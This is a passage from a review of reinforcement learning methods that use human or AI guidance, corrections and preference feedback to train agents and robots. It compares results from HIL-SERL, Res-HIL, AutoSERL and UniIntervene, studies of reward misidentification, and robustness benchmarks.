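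But "eventually" can mean a very long time, because with α at 1, a state that the model wrongly places 10 units farther away than another is about 22,000 times less likely to be chosen. Random errors tend to cancel out over many answers, but people may share a misconception that more answers won't correct, such as judging by straight-line distance when a wall is in the way. The argument also depends on random actions being able to get from some visited state to the next useful one. That is easy in four rooms but hard in the drawing task, where every wrong stroke leaves a mark, so the researchers had to keep the random phases short and let the robot extend its range slowly.

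The assumption that the agent learns correctly from whatever it has done is also questionable. If it wanders around the house before reaching the bedroom, hindsight relabelling treats the whole detour as a good example. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) showed mathematically that existing methods of this kind do not necessarily improve the policy, although a simple modification guarantees improvement under some assumptions. In experiments on reaching goals, *Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective* (2022) found that agents did better when they learned the long-term value of actions than when they imitated their own past. People's wrong answers never enter the policy's training directly, but they change which experiences the agent collects and so can still affect the routes it learns.

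Finally, HuGE needs a goal that someone can specify as a state. A request to walk quietly is about how the robot reaches that state. Someone could rate states reached by a noisy route lower, but that would only change where the agent explores next. It would not train the policy to take the quiet route. Keeping people's judgements out of the goal protects it from their mistakes, but also excludes any preferences that the goal state doesn't capture.

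### Saying how an action should change

*Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (2025) uses "guidance" for any human input, about actions or states, that biases an agent's exploration. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Feedback-based Exploration* (Scholten, Wout and colleagues, 2019), a person watches the agent and occasionally signals that a control should go up or down. The agent adjusts its action accordingly but still learns from the task's reward.

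The person gives only a direction, so the method, PPMP, has to decide how far to move. It trains ten versions of the policy's output and measures how much they disagree. For a single control, the action becomes

a = a₀ + h · (0.25 + 0.5G)

where a₀ is the action the agent would otherwise have taken, h is +1 for up and −1 for down, and the term in brackets is a fraction of the control's full range. G is the variance among the ten outputs divided by the sum of that variance and a fixed variance for the human signal. It is close to 1 when the ten disagree strongly and close to 0 when they agree, so corrections shrink from three quarters of the range to a quarter as the policy settles. A separate network learns to predict the corrected actions. The agent follows its prediction when it estimates that doing so will earn more than its own choice.

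Scholten and colleagues tested PPMP on three simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, driving a car up a hill and landing a spacecraft. Over ten runs per task with simulated corrections, PPMP learned in fewer steps and performed better in the end than the same kind of learner without feedback. Results were similar when three people each trained the agent four times. A method that learned from corrections alone failed when more than 10% of them were wrong, while PPMP was hardly affected.

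PPMP's most informative test used a simulated teacher that could fly the spacecraft but not land it. The agent still learned to land, because it also learned from the task's reward. A method that only chooses among its advisers' policies could not have done this. But PPMP, unlike HuGE, needs a task reward that correctly describes success.

Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025), in *CueLearner*, extended this idea so that the person does not have to keep watching. People first label random actions with a direction of improvement, such as "more to the left". A model learns from these labels how to improve an action, and the agent applies the model repeatedly until the suggested changes become small. While the agent trains, the model adjusts its actions in every second episode, and these adjustments stop after a fixed number of episodes. The agent learns from both kinds of episode, using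 only the task's sparse reward.

In simulated billiards, 500 to 1,000 labels cut training steps by about a third. When the labels only rated actions as good or bad, five times as many were needed for the same gain. The original labels also worked better than a simple rule to hit the closest ball. In the second task, a four-legged robot had to reach a goal without collisions. It learned little without guidance, but 350 to 500 labels were enough for it to start learning. With good-or-bad labels, it needed almost ten times as many.

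The second result is weaker evidence for human feedback, because 50 to 100 demonstrated actions were also enough, and a simple rule to walk towards the goal, which an engineer could write in a minute, worked about as well as those demonstrations. But in billiards, the labels contained information that the obvious rule missed.

Programs generated the labels in these comparisons, and each result is an average of five runs. In a separate trial, the researchers gave 500 labels themselves in under 40 minutes and trained a navigation policy in simulation. A real robot then used this policy to get through several obstacle courses with few collisions. The researchers did not test a policy trained any other way on the same courses, so the trial does not show that guidance made the policy more robust.

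Schiavi and colleagues also used simulated labels to correct a finished policy after conditions changed. Rotating the robot's distance sensor by 15 degrees lowered its success rate from 93% to 72%, and 500 new labels raised it to 82%. Labels did not help in a very different building, where the success rate fell from 68% to 65% with limited corrections and to 61% with unrestricted ones. A program that planned routes with knowledge of the building reached 93%. The feedback was useful for repairing a small fault after it appeared, but this differs from making the policy robust to such faults beforehand.

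### AI judges as guides

HuGE's comparisons are simple enough to hand over to an AI model, which can answer questions about promising states at any hour. *Intelligent Go-Explore* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2024) used GPT-4, a leading language model at the time, to make all three of Go-Explore's decisions: which earlier state to return to, what to do there, and which new states to keep for later.

They then took these decisions away from GPT-4 one at a time. The table shows success rates over 25 runs on a grid-world task of putting one object next to another and on a text-based cooking game:

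| Version | Grid world | Cooking game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 makes all three decisions | 84% | 92% |
| Random choice of state | 48% | 76% |
| Every new state kept | 64% | 64% |
| Random actions | 24% | 0% |
| Go-Explore with visit counts | 4% | 0% |

The choice of state, which HuGE bases on people's answers, made a clear difference in the grid world, but the difference in the cooking game could be due to chance. GPT-4's choice of actions mattered much more on both tasks, so most of the advantage over ordinary Go-Explore came from having a capable player choose the actions, whereas HuGE explores randomly. The system also only looked for a solution to each task and did not train a policy that could repeat it.

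Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues (2025), in *SENSEI*, used GPT-4 more like one of HuGE's volunteers, but without a specific goal. It compared pairs of images and picked the more interesting one, and a model learned to score images from its answers. The agent then explored with the reward

interest + β · disagreement

where the second term is ensemble disagreement about what will happen next. The weight β is larger in interesting situations. An agent in a dungeon game therefore tends to head for a key first and then try out unfamiliar actions with it.

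In the dungeon game, over ten runs, these agents interacted more with keys, doors and chests than agents that followed disagreement alone. Most studies of human feedback leave out this kind of comparison with an automatic novelty bonus. The comparison also measures behaviour during exploration instead of a final score. The model of the world that the agents built while exploring helped them learn specific tasks quickly afterwards. The guidance still depended on novelty search, because GPT-4 needed images to compare, and Sancaktar and colleagues collected them with 500,000 steps of disagreement-driven exploration in the dungeon game and a million steps with a simulated robot arm at a desk.

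These results support the idea that a judge with common sense can direct exploration better than novelty does. They are weaker evidence about human feedback, because no person watched the agents and responded to what they did. The judge was GPT-4, which applied general knowledge learned largely from human writing.

Some recent systems also let AI judges set the goal. In *SPEAR* (2026), a model that interprets images compares a robot's results, and its preferences become the reward. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) partly separates setting the goal from guiding exploration. The same kind of model checks whether the robot has succeeded, while a separate exploration bonus rewards the robot for following a computer-generated video of the task, which leads it to states worth checking. But the system adds the bonus to the success reward at every step, so the bonus can still become part of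 the goal unless it is potential-based.

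## Robot training with human corrections

In HuGE, people's answers determine where the robot explores, but the robot has to find its own actions. In an intervention, a person takes the controls and supplies the actions as well.

This makes interventions powerful but their effect harder to interpret. A robot that improves after a person corrects it may have copied the person's movements, learned which situations to avoid, or simply practised in more useful ones.

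### How HIL-SERL trains a robot

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, introduced HIL-SERL, a system that trains robot arms on real hardware from camera images. Several later systems build on it or use it as the method to beat. Its tasks included pushing a memory card (RAM) into a motherboard, fitting part of a car dashboard with two arms, and flipping an object in a pan. Training for each task usually goes as follows:

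1. An operator steers the robot through the task with a 3D mouse and marks the camera images that show success. Collecting about 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure takes around five minutes.
2. A classifier learns from these images to recognise success, generally with over 95% accuracy. The robot gets a positive reward when the classifier detects success and nothing otherwise.
3. The operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations.
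4. The robot practises while the operator watches. If it gets stuck or heads for a position it can't recover from, the operator takes over for a while and then hands back control.
5. The operator steps in often at first and less as the robot improves, until it no longer needs help.

The labelled images define the goal, so the corrections affect only how the robot reaches it.

HIL-SERL stores its data in two buffers. The demonstration buffer starts with the recorded demonstrations, and the practice buffer holds everything that happens during live training. The operator's corrections go into both, while the robot's own actions go only into the practice buffer. Each training batch draws half its data from each buffer.

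This gives corrections a lot of weight. Suppose the demonstrations contain 2,000 steps and the robot has practised for 30,000 steps, 3,000 of them under the operator's control. The demonstration buffer then holds 5,000 steps and the practice buffer 30,000, so the algorithm draws each corrected step seven times as often as each step the robot chose itself.

The algorithm estimates the future reward of each action and shifts the policy towards actions with higher estimates. The robot can therefore replace an operator's movement with a better one instead of simply copying it.

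Luo and colleagues warned operators against repeatedly making long interventions that end in success, especially early in training, because these inflate the value estimates and make learning unstable. This is probably because the stored data no longer reflect what the robot would achieve alone. If the robot often tilts the memory card and the operator always straightens it and finishes the job, a tilted card is usually followed by a reward in the data. The algorithm may then assign a high value to that situation, even for actions that would fail without help, and the robot may not learn to avoid tilting the card. When the operator makes only a short correction and lets the robot finish the job, the data better reflect the robot's own ability.

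### Results on real tasks

Luo and colleagues trained twelve policies, and each succeeded in all 100 of its test trials. Three of them, run in sequence, also assembled a small IKEA shelf in all ten attempts. Each policy took between 1 and 2.5 hours to train, except the one for fitting a timing belt over pulleys, which took 6 hours.

Policies trained by imitation succeeded in 49.7% of trials on average. For ten of the tasks, the imitation method was HG-DAgger, in which a person also takes over when the robot does badly, but the robot learns to copy the corrections. Luo and colleagues gave HG-DAgger the same number of practice attempts as HIL-SERL and aimed for a similar number of corrections. For the other two tasks, the imitation policies copied 50 or 200 demonstrations.

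The HIL-SERL policies were also faster, averaging 5.4 seconds per task compared with 9.6 for imitation. This is because HIL-SERL discounts later rewards. On the RAM task, HIL-SERL took 4.8 seconds on average and imitation took 8.3. With that task's discount factor of 0.97 and ten steps per second, a reward of 1 is worth 0.23 at the start of the attempt if it comes after 4.8 seconds, but only 0.08 if it comes after 8.3. Imitation training does not reward a policy for working faster than the operator.

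These trials show that the finished policies were reliable, but not how often repeating the training would produce such a policy. One of the twelve results involved no corrections. Live corrections were impractical for whipping a single block out of a Jenga tower, so the robot learned that task from 30 demonstrations and its own practice.

### What the corrections contributed

To measure the effect of human help, Luo and colleagues removed parts of it on three tasks:

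| Human help | RAM insertion | Dashboard assembly | Object flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| None during practice, no demonstrations | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 200 demonstrations, no corrections | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| 20 demonstrations and corrections | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The object-flipping task provides little evidence about corrections, because the robot learned it perfectly from demonstrations and practice. Luo and colleagues also described interventions on this task as difficult and undesirable.

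On the other two tasks, ten times as many demonstrations could not replace the corrections. The robot's mistakes lead it into positions that a skilled operator would never reach, so demonstrations of good attempts do not cover them. Corrections start from those positions, where the robot needs help.

Corrections alone were not enough either. Robots trained with HG-DAgger copied a similar amount of human input but succeeded in only 29% of trials on RAM insertion and 41% on dashboard assembly. The robot reached 100% only with both corrections and its own trial and error.

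The comparison cannot show which part of a correction helped. A person who takes over signals that the attempt is going badly, supplies better actions, and moves the robot to a position from which it can practise something useful. The version without corrections lacked all three. It also had only a sparse reward, with no novelty bonus or hand-written reward for progress, so the experiment doesn't show that people guide exploration better than an automatic method would.

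Luo and colleagues recorded where the robot's gripper went during RAM training. Its visits gradually formed a funnel leading to the slot, concentrated around the demonstrations and corrections. The HG-DAgger robot was less successful, but its visits were more spread out, even though Luo and colleagues credited reinforcement learning with exploring a wider range of states. The corrections seem to have helped the reinforcement learning robot search close to a route that worked, which makes exploration more efficient but not broader.

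### Recovery from disturbances

Luo and colleagues also tested the finished policies by disturbing the robot's tasks. They moved the motherboard while the robot was inserting the memory card, and changed the shape and position of the timing belt during assembly. They forced the grippers open after the robot picked something up, and pulled a USB connector out of its grip. In the examples they showed, the robot followed the moving target or picked the object up again and carried on.

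This evidence of policy robustness is qualitative. Luo and colleagues reported no success rates for the disturbed attempts and did not test a policy trained without corrections under the same disturbances.

They attributed these recoveries to the robot's coordinates and its own exploration, not to the corrections. The robot measures its coordinates from the gripper's starting position instead of from a fixed point in the room, so a moving motherboard looks much like a different starting position, and the robot had practised with many of those. They thought it learned behaviour such as letting go of a badly held connector and grasping it again by exploring during training. The operator may have demonstrated some of these recoveries while correcting the robot, but the experiment can't separate the effect of those demonstrations from that of exploration.

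The disturbances were also fairly mild. The robot worked in the same place with the same kinds of objects, and Luo and colleagues noted that they had not varied conditions extensively or tested the policies in unstructured environments.

### Learning from the person's actions and from the takeover itself

Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026), in *Res-HIL*, partly separated the two kinds of information in a correction. Their robot, developed at Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, starts with a policy that imitates 20 demonstrations. That policy stays fixed, and a second network learns an adjustment to its output:

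action = action of the fixed policy + learned adjustment

The second network then learns from each takeover in two ways. First, it imitates the operator's correction. If the fixed policy would have moved the gripper 2 mm to the right and the operator moves it 5 mm instead, the network learns to add 3 mm. Second, it receives a penalty for each of the robot's last three steps before the takeover, which is 0.05 for the last step, 0.03 for the second-to-last and 0.018 for the third-to-last, compared with a reward of 10 for success.

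On an easy version of a peg-in-hole task, the full system reached 100% success after 8 minutes. Without the penalty, it reached 92% after 30 minutes, and the operator had to keep stepping in. Without the examples, it reached only 20%. This suggests that the robot learned much more from the operator's actions than from the timing of the takeovers. But HIL-SERL also reached 100% on this task without separate training to copy the operator, so the 20% partly reflects Res-HIL's design.

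Starting from an imitation policy helped most on a longer task, where the robot had to lead a cable around an obstacle and plug it in. HIL-SERL never succeeded within its 45 minutes of training. Res-HIL reached a success rate of 88% with two cameras and 100% with three, compared with 46% and 70% for the fixed imitation policy alone.

Iavorskaia and colleagues also reported that recording 100 demonstrations of the cable task took about an hour, and that a policy imitating them reached 80% with two cameras and 92% with three. At the same pace, recording 20 demonstrations would take 12 minutes, so adding 45 minutes of supervised practice brings the total to roughly an hour as well. For about the same amount of the operator's attention, corrections and practice therefore scored 8 percentage points higher than imitating 100 demonstrations in each version of the task. That gain is useful, but much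 smaller than the comparison with the 20-demonstration policy suggests.

The comparison with a robot that practised alone is less informative, because almost any working method would have beaten that robot. It used ResFiT, which also learns adjustments to a fixed imitation policy but gets no live help. Pure imitation of its 100 starting demonstrations succeeded in 84% of attempts on the easy peg task, but after practice the robot succeeded in 4% there and 0% on the other tasks. Within the time allowed, practice apparently made the robot worse.

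ResFiT worked far better in an experiment by Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, who trained a robot hand with 16 joints to pick up objects, place them and open a drawer. They started with imitation and added one ingredient at a time. Summed over their five tasks, the results were:

| Training | Successes in 130 attempts |
|---|---|
| Imitation of demonstrations | 70 |
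| Added practice without help (ResFiT) | 95 |
| Added human takeovers | 93 |
| Added a world model that predicts takeovers | 122 |

Adding human takeovers made almost no difference to final success, with at most one more or one fewer successful attempt on each task. This is a more direct test of live corrections than most, and it is evidence against the idea that they always help. Takeovers may add less when a robot already has a competent starting policy and can learn enough from its own practice.

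The improvement came with the last ingredient. The world model predicts the next state, the reward, whether the attempt will end, and the probability that the operator will take over at the next step. The policy learns to prefer actions with a high score:

score = reward − end of attempt − 0.4 × takeover − disagreement

The first three terms on the right are predictions, and the last is the spread among five predictions of the next state. An action with a 50% chance of leading to a takeover loses 0.20, while one with a 10% chance loses 0.04. The system keeps the takeover prediction out of the reward, so an operator's habits do not enter its estimates of how much reward each action will bring.

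On the drawer task, this reduced the share of steps under human control at the end of training from 11.3% to 1.8%. But the world model also improved the value estimates in other ways, so predicting takeovers cannot explain the whole rise from 93 successes to 122. Yin and colleagues switched off only the takeover term on two tasks and found that the robot took longer to become independent. They did not report success rates for that version. The same operator trained every robot and knew which method was running, and each method was trained only once per task.

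A robot trained this way learns to avoid situations where a person would step in. That can make practice safer and less tiring for the operator, but the human feedback discourages exploration of risky places, much as it did for the cautious agents trained on fixed recordings.

### When the corrections are poor

All of this assumes that the person controls the robot well. An operator can guide a robot arm fairly smoothly with a 3D mouse, but a humanoid robot with jointed hands is much harder to control. In *ROVE* (2026), researchers at XPENG Robotics and three universities had operators control such a robot with motion-capture equipment and a virtual-reality headset. Before taking over, the operator had to match the robot's posture as closely as possible. Even skilled operators then hesitated, pulled the hand back or needed time to adjust.

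HG-DAgger trains the robot to copy everything the operators did, and this made the robot perform worse. On both of the study's tasks, erasing marks from a whiteboard and putting bread in a toaster, HG-DAgger policies succeeded less often than policies trained on demonstrations alone. The HG-DAgger policies also moved hesitantly, as the operators had.

The researchers estimated which parts of a correction were worth learning. The robot loses 1 point for every step and 500 for a failed attempt. The system also subtracts 500 when the operator has finished adjusting and starts to make progress. The robot's mistake and the operator's early adjustments therefore count as leading to failure, but the recovery that follows does not.

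The system then estimates the value of each situation, giving more weight to the better outcomes it has seen. The training loss weights errors by a number τ when the estimate is too low and by 1 − τ when it is too high. Suppose half the attempts from some position end with a total of −100 and the other half with −500. The estimate is the average, −300, when τ is 0.5, but rises to −140 when τ is 0.9, which is much closer to what a good recovery achieves. The system labels the 30% of short action sequences that most improve on these estimates as good, and the policy learns to produce actions that fit that label.

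Over three rounds of practice and correction, the success rate rose from 45% to 80% on the whiteboard task and from 56.7% to 86.7% on the toaster task. On average, the method also did better than the researchers' version of a training method from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. That method treats everything the operator does after the adjustment phase as good.

The timing of the 500-point penalty may matter. In one comparison, success on the whiteboard was 65% when the penalty came after the adjustment and 50% when it came at the start of the takeover. That is a difference of only three attempts in twenty, so it could be chance.

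These results concern the quality of a person's actions, which is a separate problem from wrong labels in preference learning. An operator can be right that the robot needs help and still show it a bad way to recover. Companies took part in both *ROVE* and *Res-HIL*, but the robots performed set test tasks, so the results do not show how well corrections would improve robots already working in homes or factories.

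### Corrections without a live operator

Having an operator watch a robot for an hour is expensive, and the operator gets tired, so several groups have tried to automate the corrections. Their experiments also test how much a live person contributes.

In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) replaced the operator with simple rules based on a single recorded demonstration. Their system, AutoSERL, compares the robot's position with a section of the recorded path that moves forward as the attempt proceeds. If the robot is more than 2 cm from the nearest point on that section, the system moves it there, unless the point lies behind it. If the robot makes no progress for 20 steps near the object, the system moves it back to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration. Once the robot completes an attempt with fewer than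 ten corrections, the system stops intervening.

AutoSERL learned six tasks, including inserting plugs, hanging up objects and opening a drawer, and succeeded in all 50 trials on each. Training took 8 to 45 minutes. HIL-SERL, with 20 demonstrations and a live operator, took 6 to 70 minutes to reach the same success rate and was faster on only one task. A robot with 20 demonstrations and no corrections, trained for as long as AutoSERL, succeeded in 20 of 50 trials on one task, 6 on another and none on the other four.

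The robot needed corrections on these tasks, but they didn't have to come from a person. It also improved on the demonstration. On the plug task, the learned policy took 54 steps, compared with 99 in the recorded attempt. When the corrections continued throughout training on the drawer task, performance peaked and then declined. Liu and colleagues attributed the decline partly to the robot relying on the corrections.

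AutoSERL still needed a person to mark each attempt as a success or failure and to choose the recovery points. The main tests also used the same starting position every time. In one experiment on the plug task, Liu and colleagues varied the starting position by up to 3 cm, and AutoSERL again did better than the robot without corrections.

Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, used a learned model to decide when to step in. The model estimates a value V between 0 and 1 for the robot's progress, and the risk that the robot is stuck is

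risk = (1 − V) × weighted sum of recent shortfalls in progress

The shortfall at each step is the expected increase in V minus the actual increase, and recent steps count for more. If two robots have stalled for the same time, one at V = 0.3 and the other at V = 0.9, the first has seven times the risk because it has much more of the task left. When the risk gets too high, the system searches its records of earlier interventions for a similar situation, finds a good position that the robot reached later in that attempt, and steers the robot towards it.

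Deng and colleagues reported that their system succeeded in 88% of attempts on average over five tasks, compared with 81% for HIL-SERL, a relative increase of 8.6%. Humans controlled 14.6% of its training steps, compared with 34.3% for HIL-SERL, a relative reduction of 57%. With 20 test attempts per task, the difference in success is seven attempts in 100, which could be chance. The reduction in human effort is large, but it does not count the effort that went into the earlier interventions in the system's memory, so people had given some of their help earlier.

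HIL-SERL's perfect scores do not always carry over to another laboratory. In the same experiment, Deng and colleagues measured 85% for HIL-SERL on RAM insertion, compared with the 100% Luo and colleagues had reported, though the robot and set-up were different.

The same group later compared the methods on a slightly different set of tasks. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, added a system that learns during training when to let the robot act alone and when to use one of two automatic helpers. One helper steers the robot back to a successful recorded path. The other is a program that carries out a plan for the task, using estimates of where the objects are. From time to time, the system also makes the robot work unaided, to check how much it has learned. Each method had 60 test attempts on each of five tasks:

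| Method | Average success | Training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| AutoSERL | 73.7% | 14.3% |
| UniIntervene | 83.7% | 18.8% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.7% | 0.8% |

AutoSERL did worst here. In one failure, when the robot closed its gripper without catching a ring, AutoSERL moved the arm back to the recorded path and the robot carried on without the ring. Its rules did not detect the empty gripper, which an operator would have noticed. The program in UniIntervene++ opened the gripper and tried again.

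UniIntervene++ removed nearly all the human control, but automatic helpers or people still controlled the robot for 56% of training steps on average. When Lin and colleagues tested the system without the task program on two tasks, success fell from 88% to zero for moving a ring and from 85% to zero for folding a towel. Learning without any corrections also gave zero success. The robot still depended on outside knowledge of how to do the task, but most of it came from a program instead of a person at the controls.

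## Tests of learned rewards and policies under changed conditions

An agent can move beyond the behavior its reward model was trained on even if its environment stays the same. As it learns to earn more predicted reward, it starts doing things that appeared in none of the clips its teacher judged, and the reward model's scores for them may be wrong. In Anthropic's split-data experiment, the reward model became gradually less reliable as the chatbot's training went on.

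In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied the problem on three simulated tasks. In Reacher, which the rating study also used, an arm has to touch a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on a patient's arm.

For each task, an expert agent trained on the true reward and was then recorded while taking random actions from 0% to 100% of the time. This gave 324 recordings, ranging from expert to useless. A simulated teacher compared every pair, 52,326 in all, without error. A reward model learned from these comparisons using the Bradley–Terry formula, and a new agent trained on the rewards it predicted.

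In the table, the first figure in each pair is for that new agent and the second is for an agent trained on the true reward. All are averages of three runs:

| Task | Preferences predicted correctly | Learned reward | True reward | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277 / 124 | −27 / 129 | 60% / 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47 / 248 | 1% / 97% |

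The reward models predicted the teacher's preferences between unfamiliar recordings very well, but agents trained with these models did the tasks badly. These agents earned more learned reward than agents that could do the tasks, so the fault was in the learned reward, not in how well the agents were trained to maximise it.

### How two features come apart

The Feeding robot moved the spoon past the patient's mouth and behind the head because the learned reward kept rising as the spoon moved forward. In a simplified version of the task, the spoon moves along a straight line and x is its position in centimetres, with the mouth at 0, negative values in front of the face and positive values behind it. The true reward is then −|x|, which is highest at the mouth, but the reward model learned something closer to x.

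The true and learned rewards rank every pair of spoon positions in front of the face the same way. For example, both rank a spoon at −5 above one at −30, so no number of comparisons between these positions can distinguish the two rewards. They disagree only past the mouth. At +20, the true reward is −20 and the learned reward is +20, so the agent keeps moving the spoon forward.

Few of the recordings covered the area past the mouth, because the expert approached from the front. The test recordings came from the same source and rarely covered that area either, so the high accuracy did not reveal the problem.

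Reacher failed for a slightly different reason. In the recordings, fast joint movement was weakly correlated with high reward, so the reward model gave speed a small positive weight. This made little difference at ordinary speeds. But the agent could fold its arm and spin far faster than anything in the recordings, and at that speed the model gave it more reward for spinning than for reaching the target.

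Distractor features, such as joint speed, have no bearing on the true reward. When Tien and colleagues removed them from the reward model's input, Reacher agents improved dramatically. Feeding agents did not, because the misleading feature in that task was the spoon's position, which the reward model needs. In Itch Scratching, performance improved greatly only when the researchers gave the reward model a ready-made signal for whether the robot had just scratched the itch. Nothing else they tried worked, including more data, larger networks and the removal of distractors.

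Hidden information caused another failure. When the reward model could not observe the food, the agent brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded only 4% of the time. An agent with the same limited view succeeded 99% of the time when trained on the true reward, so the available information was enough to do the task but not to work out what the teacher wanted.

Wrong labels made the problem worse, and the harm is hard to detect. When Tien and colleagues used several of B-Pref's flawed teachers, the agents performed much worse even though the reward models still predicted preferences accurately. In one test, fewer than 3% of the answers were wrong, and adding more data with the same error rate seemed to do further harm. PEBBLE had still worked on Walker with a higher error rate, so the damage may also depend on whether the errors strengthen a misleading pattern.

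In a preliminary test by Tien and colleagues, agents still performed poorly when feedback continued during training. Continued feedback could plausibly help, because a person who saw the spoon behind the patient's head would object at once. Kaufmann and colleagues also argue in their survey that people can refine the reward as the agent learns. For the test, Tien and colleagues took ten recordings of the latest agent, had the simulated teacher compare them with each other and with the old recordings, retrained both models briefly, and repeated this 50 times. Penalising the agent for straying from the original recordings made performance even worse.

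This failure does not happen in every task. On HalfCheetah, where the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, the learned reward roughly matched the true one after several thousand comparisons. Christiano and colleagues' robots also learned well from 700 human answers given throughout training. Still, an accurate reward model is weak evidence that an agent trained on it will perform well. The only way to find out is to train the agent and observe its behavior.

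### Attempts to repair the reward

In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built six small grid-world tasks that each contain a misleading pattern. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. If the recorded agents walked straight to the goal and stopped there, still water predicts success, and a reward model may learn to reward standing still anywhere.

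The IMPEC method picks the recording whose rank would reveal most about the uncertain parts of the reward model, then has the teacher place it in a single ranked list. With 15 recordings already ranked, the teacher can place a new one in four comparisons, since each comparison halves the number of possible positions. Those four answers yield 15 preferences, because the new recording's place implies a preference between it and each of the others.

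With the same number of comparisons, IMPEC raised the average return from 12.9 to 18.1 on an empty grid and from 8.7 to 17.7 on a grid with lava, mainly because fewer runs failed completely by learning the misleading pattern. But each task had only five runs, and Chen and colleagues described the statistical evidence as not particularly strong. They also kept the teacher's error rate low. A single wrong answer can put a recording in the wrong place, making several of the implied preferences wrong too.

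The other three tasks test a change in conditions more directly, because a pattern that holds 90% of the time in training disappears in the test. For instance, keys are mostly yellow in training but can be any colour in the test. On the task where the goal's location changed, IMPEC raised the average return from 3.5 to 7.2. It made little difference on the other two.

More careful questions help only if some recording shows the two features apart. Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026), in *GIFT*, instead brought in outside knowledge. Suppose a person shows a robot how to pack a paintbrush, and the robot later finds modelling clay, a toothbrush and a scrubbing brush. A reward based on appearance may favour the scrubbing brush, and one based on similar names may favour the toothbrush. GIFT works as follows:

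1. A language model compares the person's demonstrations with ordinary robot movements in the same scenes and writes down the likely intent, such as "pack art supplies".
2. In a new scene, the language model decides which objects matter for that intent. It treats the clay as a paintbrush and the other two as irrelevant.
3. The robot scores possible movements with its original learned reward, as if the clay were a paintbrush.

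GIFT doesn't change the reward or require the person to state the intent. In simulation, Amin and colleagues tested it on four tasks with more than 50 unfamiliar objects. They measured how often the reward gave the higher score to the movement the person would prefer from a pair. GIFT did about 20% better than the next-best method on packing a backpack and storing things in a drawer, and 7% better on carrying a mug and sweeping up a spill. One of the other methods used the same language model without an inferred intent, so inferring the intent seems to have helped.

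However, this measures how well the reward predicts preferences, which Tien and colleagues' reward models also did well. On a physical arm, GIFT favoured the right objects, but it scored sets of only four candidate movements, which is a much easier test than an agent searching freely for the highest reward. GIFT also learned from demonstrations rather than feedback on the robot's behaviour, and its information about art supplies came from the language model.

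### Measuring the robustness of a finished policy

A correct reward does not guarantee a robust policy. Two recent benchmarks show how researchers now measure policy robustness.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) extends LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tabletop tasks on which many robot policies now score above 90%. Policies with high scores can still fail to respond to changes in a task. In some cases, a policy made its usual grasping movement after researchers had removed the object, or moved in nearly the same way when they replaced its instructions with meaningless text.

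The benchmark has 42 kinds of change, of which 22 are in place before the robot starts, such as a different camera angle, and 20 happen while it works, such as someone moving the target. The researchers tested 17 policies on eight tasks. Changes made while the robot worked lowered success by 26.5 percentage points on average, and every policy lost at least 16 points.

Which policy counts as more robust depends on whether the drop in success rate is measured in percentage points or as a share of the original rate. When conditions changed during the attempt, the success rate of OpenVLA, an open-source robot model, fell from 64.6% to 36.4%, while that of an improved version, OpenVLA-OFT, fell from 97.1% to 64.6%. The improved version lost more points (32.5 against 28.2) but kept a larger share of its original success rate (67% against 56%).

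A policy's success under single changes is also weak evidence that it will succeed under several at once. Five policies each succeeded at least 69% of the time under one change and at least 86% of the time under another. If the two changes caused failures independently, each policy would have succeeded at least 63% of the time under both together, but the actual rates were between 9% and 13%.

Training on examples of a change can greatly improve performance under that change. The researchers trained π0.5, a model from Physical Intelligence, on ten recordings from each of eight tasks with altered conditions. On different tasks with the same five kinds of alteration, its success rate rose from 47.9% to 70.1%. Most of the gain came from tasks with obstacles in the robot's path, where success rose from 19.8% to 96.3%. The benchmark's training recordings came from people, π0.5 itself and another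 AI system, so the improvement can't be attributed to human data alone.

*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) focuses on reinforcement learning algorithms, including many designed for robustness. Some of the robust algorithms vary gravity or friction during training, and others train the agent against a program that pushes it or distorts its observations. The main comparison covered 20 algorithms and 220 specific disturbances, with five training runs per algorithm. On a scale set by fixed reference scores for each task, the robust algorithms led the standard ones by 10.3 points under the mildest disturbances but by only 5.1 under the strongest. Both groups performed much worse as the disturbances grew stronger. An algorithm's intended purpose did not reliably predict which disturbances it handled best.

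Neither benchmark shows whether human feedback makes agents more robust. The robust algorithms in RobustRLlib do not learn from people's judgements, and the main results of LIBERO-Pro2.0 do not compare policies that differ only in whether people gave feedback. HIL-SERL's disturbance trials also lacked such a comparison.

Such a test looks feasible. In the AutoSERL experiment, robots trained with a live operator were as successful as those trained with automatic corrections. Disturbing both groups in the same way would give a good idea of what the operator adds.

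### Reinforcement learning as a rival explanation

If a robot trained with human corrections handles changed conditions better than one that imitates demonstrations, the reason may be practice rather than the corrections. While practicing, a robot encounters situations that good demonstrations miss, and it may learn to recover from them without human help.

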